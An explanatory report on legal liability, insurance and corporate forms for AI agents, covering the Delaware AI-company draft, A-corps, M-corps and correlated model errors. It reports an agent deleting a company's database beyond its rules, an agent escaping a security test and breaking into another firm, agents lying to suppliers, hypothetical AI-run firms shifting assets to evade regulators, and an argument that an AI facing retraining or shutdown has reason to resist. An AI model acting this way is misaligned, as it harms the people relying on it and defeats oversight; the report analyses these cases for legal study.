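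In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped companies like PocketOS. It would have covered claims by businesses as well as individuals. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, which is often the hardest link to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments failed to agree, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

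### Criminal law

Only a prosecutor could normally bring criminal charges, and they would have to prove a guilty state of mind. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, or who intentionally break into one and cause damage. Nobody at PocketOS, Anysphere or Anthropic meant to delete the database. The agent chose to delete a volume, but the law does not recognise software as having intentions. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* (2026) argues that investigators will therefore look at what the organisation knew and whether it restricted the agent properly.

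Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers recklessness in some cases, meaning that someone knowingly took an unreasonable risk. This would be hard to prove against Crane, who says he did not know what the token could do. The token was also valid and belonged to his company.

A prosecutor would have a stronger case if an agent broke into someone else's system and its operator had known it might. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who was liable. On 16 November, California filed a civil suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. Both allegations concern the company's own conduct,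 so the state does not have to prove what the agent intended.

### When nobody can trace the decision

PocketOS had unusually good evidence because it knew which agent sent the command, which token it used and when. The agent also wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. Railway's log of the command is more reliable than the confession, because any explanation an agent gives afterwards may leave out the deciding factor.

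Other victims may have much less evidence. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of other agents, so that no person can reconstruct who decided what. Without records, a plaintiff may not be able to prove that a particular company's carelessness caused the loss. A counterparty may not even know which company, or which AI, it was dealing with.

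Current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap. They propose a public register that links every agent to a person or company, along with machine-readable rules that a program checks before each action. In the PocketOS case, the lawyers would have learned nothing new from a register, but checking the rules first might have blocked the deletion.

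### Proposals for deciding who should pay

Some officials think existing law is sufficient. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports Ferguson as saying that when companies claimed to have lost control of an AI system, the logs later showed it following instructions. He wants to use the FTC's current powers in such cases.

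The PocketOS agent does not fit this description well, since nobody told it to delete anything. But Brinsa points out that it used only the access people had given it. Ferguson's remarks are not law, and he does not hold developers responsible for everything their software does. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews, arguing that a company is not liable merely for supplying a tool that has lawful uses. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do.

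The FTC could apply the same distinction to PocketOS by asking whether Anysphere's advertising exaggerated Cursor's safeguards, without having to prove anything about the agent's intentions. But even if the FTC won, the rental firms might get nothing, because a 2021 Supreme Court ruling sharply limited the FTC's power to obtain money for victims.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, argues that because AI systems lack intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. A company should not owe less care because it has replaced a human with software. To apply this standard to PocketOS, a court could ask what a competent engineer with the same access would have done. That engineer would have checked what was on the volume before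 deleting it, so PocketOS would be liable to the rental firms as if an employee had made the mistake.

This would close the gap in agency law, but the rental firms would still face contractual limits and the rule against claims for purely financial loss. Courts would also need to decide how good an agent must be. A human standard works when an agent deletes a database, but it is less useful when an agent makes thousands of decisions an hour or fails in a way no person would.

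Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a company may use a risky technology too much under a negligence rule, because if it takes proper care it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability makes the company count those accidents as a cost of using the technology.

If deployers were strictly liable, the rental firms could claim from PocketOS without proving that it had been careless with its tokens or backups. PocketOS would have a reason to limit its agents' access, but a large claim might bankrupt it. If developers were strictly liable, the companies responsible would have more money to pay claims. But Anthropic could not see PocketOS's backups or choose its tokens, and customers who expected Anthropic to pay might take less care. The cheapest precaution was probably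 Railway's 48-hour delay. Railway is neither the deployer nor the developer, so a rule that covered only those two would have given it less reason to act.

Blycha and colleagues object that strict liability could discourage companies that cannot practically control or insure the risk from using agents. Supporters could reply that a company should not use an agent whose benefits are smaller than the harm it does.

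Weinstock and his colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain suggest treating AI systems differently according to how dangerous they are and whether someone is accountable for them. As Farrar explains, they borrow from medieval English law on animals. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and the owner pays for its mistakes. A dangerous system with an owner is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation, while a dangerous system without one is like a wolf. The PocketOS agent had an owner, but the scheme doesn't specify how PocketOS and its three suppliers should divide the cost.

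### Directors' duties

A company's directors may also be held responsible for how it uses agents. They owe their duty mainly to the company, so the rental firms could not normally sue them for breaching that duty. Shareholders can bring a claim on the company's behalf, and a bankruptcy trustee can do so if the company fails.

In Delaware, the *Caremark* decision of 1996 requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and to respond to its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, the most important risk the company faced.

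Data is about as important to PocketOS as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But shareholders suing the directors must prove bad faith, not just poor judgment, so a board that discussed its agents' access and made a bad decision would probably not be liable. In 2022, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a claim over a major cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, partly because the directors had not broken any law or knowingly ignored their duties. At a small firm like PocketOS, the founder may also be the main shareholder, which would make such a lawsuit unlikely.

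Other countries' laws can be stricter. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2022 Australian ruling that a financial services company broke its statutory duties by managing a known cyber risk badly. They also argue that directors should know about agents that staff use without permission. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the duty to act in the company's best interests is flexible enough to cover decisions about adopting AI, but notes that this duty is rarely enforced.

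### What insurance covers

Several kinds of business insurance could apply to an agent's mistakes, and each covers a different part of the loss.

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The standard American policy does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it would not cover the deleted database. The policy might pay if an agent running a warehouse caused a forklift to hit a visitor.

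Cyber insurance can pay to restore data and replace lost income, but some policies pay only after an attack or security breach. PocketOS had neither, because its own agent used its own valid token. It would need a policy that also covers accidental system failures. Even then, cover for lost income usually begins only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours.

Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' claims that a company's product or service failed, so it fits the rental firms' claims against PocketOS best. Directors' and officers' insurance would pay for a shareholder lawsuit. Neither usually covers deliberate wrongdoing. If an agent lied to a supplier, as several did in Vending-Bench, an insurer could call the lie deliberate, while the company could say that no person intended it.

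Insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. Since January 2026, the American firm Verisk has offered standard wording that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Insurers have little past data for estimating losses, and one faulty model could cause many claims at once.

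Specialist insurance is filling part of the gap. In 2025 Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. An insurer offering such cover has to test the system first, which gives the buyer a reason to fix obvious problems. But testing only the model would have missed the token at PocketOS, and an insurer that required recent, separate backups might have refused to pay.

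## Companies with an AI manager and no human one

PocketOS had a founder who could restore the backup, answer angry customers and call a lawyer, but a company with only an AI manager has no human to do these things. Politicians in Delaware and Argentina are considering bills that would explicitly allow such companies, and at least one legal scholar thinks American law may already allow them.

### Bayern's company without members

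In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how a person could leave a piece of software in charge of a company. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common legal form for small American businesses. An LLC's owners, called members, write an operating agreement on how the company makes decisions, and state law gives them a great deal of freedom over what it contains. The method has four steps:

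1. One person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The agreement also keeps the company going if it ever has no members.
4. She resigns.

The company is still a legal person, and no human has the right to overrule the program that runs it. The program has no rights of its own, but through the company it can do most of what a legal person can do.

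The last step is doubtful. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can sometimes override such a rule. Critics replied that no legislature meant to allow ownerless companies, and that judges would read the statutes accordingly. But an owner who only wants an AI manager can stay on as a member and never overrule the agent.

Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that several states also recognise businesses that run on blockchain software. These businesses usually rely on passive programs that carry out fixed rules, according to the corporate governance institute ECGI, so most of them don't have anything close to an AI manager.

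### The Delaware draft

In June 2026 a Delaware committee proposed a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026).

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, which can be a person or a Delaware business such as an LLC. The member puts in the money, receives the profits, can read every record and can close the company at any time. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but the agent would own no part of it. An AIC that loses its member must close, and the operating agreement cannot change this, so Bayern's method would not work for an AIC.

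The manager is an AI agent that the member chooses. It runs the business without routine human supervision and must record every action it takes. The draft makes it the company's agent in the legal sense, which the *Restatement* says a computer program cannot be. If the company loses its AI manager, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. An AIC can pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but its founding document must describe that purpose in reasonable detail.

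**Capital.** The member must put in enough cash to make the company "adequately capitalized", and must add more whenever that is needed to keep it so. To pass this test, the company must:

- be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time
- have enough capital for the kind of business it does
- own more than it owes, including debts that may arise later, by at least a minimum amount
- hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to it.

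The draft leaves the minimum to Delaware's Secretary of State.

**Knowledge and intent.** Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or meant, which is hard to establish for software. Under § 81-103, a court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent has or can work out given its abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequence a sensible person would have foreseen.

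In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about what it was paying for soda. The agent had the real price in its records, and anyone would expect a supplier to rely on the false one. If an AIC's agent did this, the supplier could point to those two facts and would not have to prove that software can know or intend anything.

The rule on knowledge may be too broad. A language model's training covers much of what has ever been published, so a court might presume that an AIC knew of an obscure safety warning that no human manager would have read. The company could presumably try to rebut this, but the draft gives no guidance on how.

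**The member's protection.** These presumptions apply to the agent and the company, but not to the member. The table shows when a victim could make the member pay.

| Situation | Can the victim reach the member's money? |
|---|---|
| The company passed the capital test and the agent did the harm on its own | Generally no |
| The company was failing the capital test at the time | Possibly, by arguing that the company was the member's tool or agent |
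| The member used the company for fraud, or to break a law it knew or should have known about | Yes |
| The member allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose | Yes |
| The member did something wrongful itself | Yes, if another law makes it liable |

If an agent set up to sell phone cases began trading onion futures, and the trades appeared in reports the member received, the member could be liable. If the agent lied to suppliers while selling phone cases, the member would probably not be liable unless it had used the company to deceive them. An owner also has an incentive to describe the company's purpose as broadly as the state will accept.

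The member owes the company duties of loyalty and care, but only the member may sue in the company's name, so a careless member would have to sue itself for the breach. A creditor can enforce the duty to add capital, and a bankruptcy trustee might have wider powers under federal law.

### The 30-month test

At first, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its rules. The sandbox would run for 30 months, and each company would have 24 months to complete its test. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would normally decide on an application within 30 days. Nobody could appeal its decision in court.

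Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency in charge of a rule could refuse. They would still have to obey criminal and consumer protection law. They would also need a plan for closing the business and the technical ability to shut the agent down. If the state had reasonable grounds to think a participant was about to break the law, it could order the company to close immediately.

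Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who owns it, that the owner has a liability shield, that the test is temporary, and where to complain. It could test its business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, not individuals. Taken literally, this definition would let an AIC in the sandbox supply a hotel but not sell a bottle of water to a guest. The restriction would keep most consumers out of the trial, but it would not protect bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by the company's delivery van.

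Reporters and researchers would learn little about individual companies, because the records that participants give the state would be exempt from public records requests. The committee would have to publish a final report, but other states would learn less from the trial if its failures were kept confidential.

Supporters argue that waiting has consequences too. Patrick Callahan, the committee's chairman, told a June meeting that AI agents already make transactions and that no one is clearly accountable when something goes wrong, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet. Delaware also has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring it more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, called a new type of company a potential "huge benefit" to that revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year.

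### Opposition in Washington and among lawyers

According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly by 19 November 2026, and a legislator on the subcommittee that studied it expects no debate before 2027. To pass, it would need the support of three-fifths of each chamber.

On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's role in the plan. He warned that his inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

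Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not properly justified it. The draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield works like that of any limited liability company.

Zeberkiewicz has a point, because an ordinary Delaware LLC with one member already has a liability shield and needs no minimum capital. The AIC is stricter in that respect. But Baker's objection is strongest against another part of the draft, which blocks two arguments that victims sometimes use against owners: that the company was merely the owner's instrument, or that it acted as the owner's agent.

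Limited liability is also harder to justify for an AIC than for a large corporation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, says companies were given separate legal status to encourage ambitious investment. Thousands of shareholders who cannot watch a manager might refuse to invest if they could lose their homes. An AIC's only member, by contrast, picks the manager, can change its training and can read everything it writes down.

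The trial also has a selection problem, because an owner who dislikes the capital test can skip the sandbox and put an agent in charge of an ordinary LLC. Participants will therefore tend to be companies that want a particular exemption or don't mind supervision, and their record may look better than that of AI-managed companies in general.

### Argentina's bill and state bans on personhood

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has gone further. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that in May he submitted a bill to the national legislature that would create a category of company for businesses that AI operates. The bill would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). That promoter could lose everything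 they own, whereas Delaware's member would normally risk only the money in the company.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that a country that makes AI systems legal persons could end up ruled by non-human corporations. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, since they pursue profit whatever the effect on human life. This is a fair point about goals, but employees may refuse to cheat, as human helpers usually did in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, and a corporation without employees loses that check.

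At least four American states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws probably would not stop an AI-managed company, because the legal person in an AIC is the company, not the software. The same is true of an ordinary LLC whose owner leaves every decision to an agent.

### Why a company with few assets takes too little care

Limited liability matters most when a company can do more damage than it can pay for. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they are too poor to pay damages. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 how being judgment-proof weakens the incentive to be careful.

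Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident after that spending, and L the harm an accident does. Society is best off when the company chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x)·L

A company with assets A can never pay more than A. If it must pay for any harm it causes, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(L, A)

The two are the same as long as A is at least L. If A is smaller, the company ignores the part of the harm it could not pay for.

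Suppose an AI-managed company runs software that controls machinery in other firms' warehouses. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm. A $50,000 safety system would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent, preventing $150,000 of expected harm (1.5 per cent of $10 million), three times its cost. But the company compares the cost with 1.5 per cent of what it would itself lose in an accident.

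| Company's assets | What the safety system saves the company | Does it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $7,500 | No |
| $2 million | $30,000 | No |
| $3.33 million | $50,000 | Indifferent |
| $5 million | $75,000 | Yes |
| $10 million or more | $150,000 | Yes |

The company has a reason to buy the system once it has about $3.3 million, which is $50,000 divided by 0.015. That is less than the full cost of the accident, because the system costs much less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If the system cost $140,000, the company would need about $9.3 million.

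Under a negligence rule, a company that buys the system pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so buying it saves the company 2 per cent of its assets instead of 1.5 per cent. That lowers the threshold to $2.5 million, which is still five times what the smallest company in the table owns.

Poor companies also enter businesses that nobody should be in. Suppose this one would earn $60,000 a year before counting accidents. The safety system would cost $50,000 a year and still leave $50,000 in expected harm, for a total cost to society of $100,000. A company with $500,000 goes without the system, expects to pay $10,000 a year in damages and makes $50,000. The expected harm to its victims and the company together is $200,000 a year.

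These problems can arise without an AI, but a human manager may also fear prison or a ruined career, and those penalties don't depend on how much money the company has. California's AB 316 stops a company from using its agent's autonomy as a defense, but the company may still lack the money to pay damages.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) uses the same problem as an argument against making AI systems legal persons, because people could use them to avoid liability. For example, if a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell victims to collect from the car, even if the car owned nothing.

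### What the capital test would change

The effect of Delaware's capital test depends heavily on the minimum the Secretary of State sets. With a minimum of $100,000, the warehouse company would stand to lose little more than that and would save only about $1,500 by buying the safety system. A minimum of $3.33 million would make the system worth buying, but it would shut out a phone-case seller that could never do more than $20,000 of damage. A sensible minimum would therefore rise with the harm a business could do. The draft partly allows for this by also requiring enough capital for the company's particular business, but it gives no formula.

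High minimums are expensive even for the right companies. The safety system has a net benefit to society of $100,000 a year. If holding $3.33 million in cash costs the owner 3 per cent a year in lost returns, that loss is also about $100,000 and cancels the benefit. Compulsory insurance could tie up less money, if insurers are willing to cover AI agents.

The duty to add capital could be much more powerful than the minimum. Suppose the warehouse company has $500,000, the accident happens and a court awards $10 million. The company now owes far more than it owns, so it fails the capital test. Under §§ 81-402 and 81-403, the member must add whatever is needed to pass, and a creditor can enforce this. Taken literally, these sections would make the member pay more than the other $9.5 million, so the member would have hardly any limited liability.

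That can't be what Zeberkiewicz intended, since he told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the reason to take part. It also conflicts with § 81-303, under which a member doesn't owe the company's debts merely because it is the member, even "by way of contribution". A court would have to reconcile the two. A in Shavell's formula would stay at $500,000 if the court favoured the member, but would include the member's assets as well as the company's if it favoured creditors.

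Even the reading that favours creditors has a gap. The draft lets individuals own AICs in general, but only entities can apply to the sandbox, and those entities can have limited liability too. If an LLC with $200,000 owned the warehouse company, the two together would have $700,000, and the safety system would save them $10,500. The committee could close the gap, because applicants must show that they are adequately capitalised themselves.

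Argentina's promoter has no such protection, but few people have $3.3 million. A promoter with $1 million would raise the total at stake to $1.5 million, which is still too little for the safety system to pay for itself.

Shavell's model also assumes that whoever runs the company cares about its money. Claudius, which gave away a PlayStation, would not have based its decision about the safety system on the company's assets or the $50,000 it could save by skipping it. With such an agent, capital compensates victims but doesn't make the manager more careful. It may still influence the member, who chose the agent and would lose the money.

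### A-corps and the problem of counting AIs

Some scholars think companies with AI managers could make agents easier to hold to account. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Salib and Goldstein begin by asking what the law should treat as one AI. Suppose a phone-case business runs on 200 copies of a model. Some order stock and others answer emails, and each copy runs for a few minutes. If one defrauds a supplier, punishing that copy achieves nothing, because it has already stopped running and the other 199 are identical.

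They divide the puzzle into two parts. Thin identity means linking each action by an AI to a human who is responsible for it. Thick identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units that each have stable, coherent goals. If owners could fully control their agents, thin identity would be enough, because the law could make the owners pay. Since owners lack full control, the law also has to influence the agents directly, which requires identifying the unit that stands to lose something.

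The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. People create and own it, but AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The register of owners provides thin identity. A supplier owed money by an A-corp doesn't need to find out which copy of an AI emailed them, because the A-corp itself owes the money.

Thick identity comes from the A-corp's resources. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and the A-corp owns both. The systems in charge have a strong reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because a program with other goals could use the bank password to spend the money on those instead. A-corps that share control with the wrong systems lose their money and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the remaining A-corps to behave like single units with consistent goals, so that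 fines can deter them. Judges would not have to decide where one AI ends and another begins.

Real shops have provided little evidence for this argument so far. Claudius didn't guard its resources from anyone, and Seymour Cash, the agent that was supposed to protect them, soon began approving refunds. The agents in Vending-Bench were far more protective of their money, so the argument may apply better to newer models.

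Market selection can reward risk-taking as well as coherence. In the warehouse example, a company that skips the safety system saves $50,000 a year. After five years, about 90 per cent of the A-corps that skipped it (0.98 to the power of 5) would have had no accident and would be $250,000 richer than the careful ones. Unless A-corps have enough at stake, selection would favour those that take the risk, so Arbel and colleagues' proposal needs something like Delaware's capital test to work.

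One set of goals might also extend over many A-corps. If 1,000 companies run on copies of the same agent and each copy aims to benefit the whole group, closing one company removes only a thousandth of the group's resources. The law would need to deter the group, but would have identified only a single company.

### M-corps that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute focus on that danger in a December 2026 paper. They call companies run by AI systems "machine corporations", or M-corps. They argue that M-corps would have the rights of companies without much of the accountability, because software, unlike people, can copy itself (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

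In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already accepts companies organised around blockchain software, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges all at once and moves whatever money it can to sister companies, including new ones set up to receive it. With nobody to imprison, the worst penalty an M-corp faces is a fine or closure, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

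Shavell's formula shows why moving assets is so effective. An owner with $5 million in one company would buy the $50,000 safety system, because it saves $75,000. If the owner puts the warehouse business in a separate company with $500,000 and keeps the other $4.5 million elsewhere, the system saves only $7,500, so the owner no longer has a financial reason to buy it, even though an accident is just as likely to hurt someone.

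People have long split businesses into many companies to limit their liability. In 1966 New York's highest court considered the case of a taxi owner who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this alone did not let an injured pedestrian reach the owner's personal assets. But each human-run company needs someone to look after it, whereas an AI agent can manage the thousandth company as easily as the first, and in seconds. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a possible extreme version, in which an AI-run company sets up another company to do something illegal and then disappear.

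The Delaware draft has some defences against this. Every test needs its own application, and an AIC can't own another AIC. It also can't pay its member if it would then fail the capital test. However, an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC, which could in turn own an AIC. The payment limit covers only transfers to the member, so it wouldn't stop an AIC from paying an inflated fee to a sister company, though creditors might challenge the fee under general laws against hiding assets. These gaps matter little while a committee approves each company. If Delaware later makes AICs permanent and drops the approvals, the $1,000 annual tax would be one of the few remaining obstacles, and a group of 1,000 companies would pay $1 million a year.

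Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also propose:

- a national register that gives each agent an ID, like a number plate, linked to a human supervisor
- a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, because proof of a company's intent may lie in millions of pages of its agent's reasoning
- more liability for developers whose agents are opaque
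- international money-laundering standards that would cut M-corps off from banks.

Delaware's draft would not satisfy them. It requires a named individual to represent the member, but that person only has to have contact details and does not have to control the agent.

Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. A group could pay 1,000 people with no savings to sign the forms. The threat of prison would deter some of them, but a court may hesitate to jail someone for a decision they never saw. Even an honest supervisor can't control every decision of an agent that makes thousands a day, so a rule that blames one person for everything may create a scapegoat without improving safety. The rule would work better if it specified what the person must be able to do, such as stop payments or shut the agent down.

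Supporters of A-corps could also reply that a ban would drive M-corps to the Marshall Islands, while a register would at least show who owns them. A register works only if registering gives honest owners something they want that dishonest owners can't easily get, such as a bank account. Both camps want to link each agent to a person, but they disagree about whether that person must be able to control the agent or need only own the company.

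### Should an AI system own anything itself?

People own A-corps, but two of the scholars who proposed them, Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, have also argued for giving AI systems some rights directly. Salib describes their argument in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview. They imagine an AI system whose goals partly differ from those of the company that owns it. The company earns more if the system does what the company wants 80 per cent of the time instead of 70, so it will retrain the system or switch it off. Either would leave the system with almost nothing it wants. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does.

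Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer peace to fighting each other. The invented numbers below show one side's payoff.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Attacking brings 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

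Now suppose that AI systems can own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides can then trade, which is worth 1 a year to each while peace lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains have a present value of 10. Keeping the peace is now worth 13 if the other side does too, while attacking is still worth 5. Colluding sellers avoid undercutting each other for the same reason.

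Trade doesn't guarantee peace. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, since it then gets 1 instead of 0. The rights make peace possible only if each side trusts the other to want it.

Safety researchers have a stronger objection. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, including winning a fight. If an AI system would gain 5 from attacking today but 20 from attacking after ten profitable years, trade would only postpone the attack. People would also need to keep having something that AI systems want to buy. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore most convincing for systems capable enough to resist but not to win, and nobody knows how long that stage would last.

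Ownership answers one complaint in *From Slaves to Synths?*, because a system with its own property has something to pay damages with. *Personhood for digital minds is good* supports this combination. It would give AI systems the right to trade, make them liable for harm, and leave votes for later. But a system is still judgment-proof unless it owns enough to cover the damages, and an AI system that can copy itself could move its property as easily as an M-corp can.

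Brensing (2026), of the AGI Rights Project, suggests a two-tier company structure as a compromise, in which an AI system has limited legal personhood and acts through operating companies that each serve a fixed purpose. *From Slaves to Synths?* doubts that AI systems need any new form of personhood, because they can already take part in commerce without it. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that legal status for AI managers is desirable only if they create more value as managers than as tools, which Luna has not yet been shown to do.

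## What changes when many firms are run by agents

An agent that bankrupts one company hurts that company's owner, suppliers and perhaps some bystanders. If thousands of companies use agents, many could fail in the same week, or react to one another too fast for anyone to step in. Competition could also push companies to drop human oversight that they would rather keep. Testing one agent in one company would not reveal these problems.

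### One fault in a hundred shops

Suppose 100 shops each use a purchasing agent, and each agent has a 2 per cent chance per month of making a mistake that ruins its shop. On average, two shops fail each month. The chance that many fail in the same month depends on whether the agents make mistakes independently.

| Source of the mistakes | Average failures per month | Chance that ten or more shops fail in one month |
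|---|---|---|
| Each agent errs independently | 2 | 1 in 29,000 |
| Half the risk comes from a shared model | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| All the risk comes from a shared model | 2 | 1 in 50 |

An owner's own risk is 2 per cent in all three rows, so she can't tell which row applies to her. The difference matters to the shops' insurers and to a supplier that can survive losing five customers in a month but not a hundred.

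Businesses already depend on only a few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. It warns that about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance similarly halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Several of the report's contributors work for insurers, which would sell the cover it recommends.

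Firms that buy agents from different suppliers may still end up with agents that make the same mistakes. Two vendors may have built their products on the same model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

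Adding more agents does not remove a shared error. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each trading agent's action into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)·σ²/N + ρ·σ²

Averaging over more agents reduces the variance that is independent between them, but not the variance they share. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, the variance for a single agent was 0.021, of which 0.010 was shared. From these figures, the average of 1,000 such agents would still have a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.00002 if the agents were independent.

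Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, only 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, a shared model benefited the people hired, who received more offers and got employers they preferred. Firms found the best applicants most often when they used the newest models, because the models' accuracy outweighed their similarity.

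These measurements depend on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if neither influenced the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, but these may partly reflect events that surprise everyone. Kim and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting only identical wrong answers, though models can independently choose the same wrong answer if it is more tempting than the others. The cause of shared errors matters little to a supplier, whose customers fail together either way, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to replace the agents with people, who might make the same mistakes.

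### Reactions too fast to interrupt

Agents can also cause trouble by responding to each other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the higher one peaked at $23.7 million. Reaching that price from $100 takes 52 rounds. The sellers changed prices about once a day, so a person had weeks to notice, but at one round a minute the same rise would have taken less than an hour.

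During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes before recovering most of it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, say that trading software probably made the fall worse. The programs that normally bought when others sold could take on only limited risk, so they could not absorb a large wave of selling. The fall in the main share-index future ended after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

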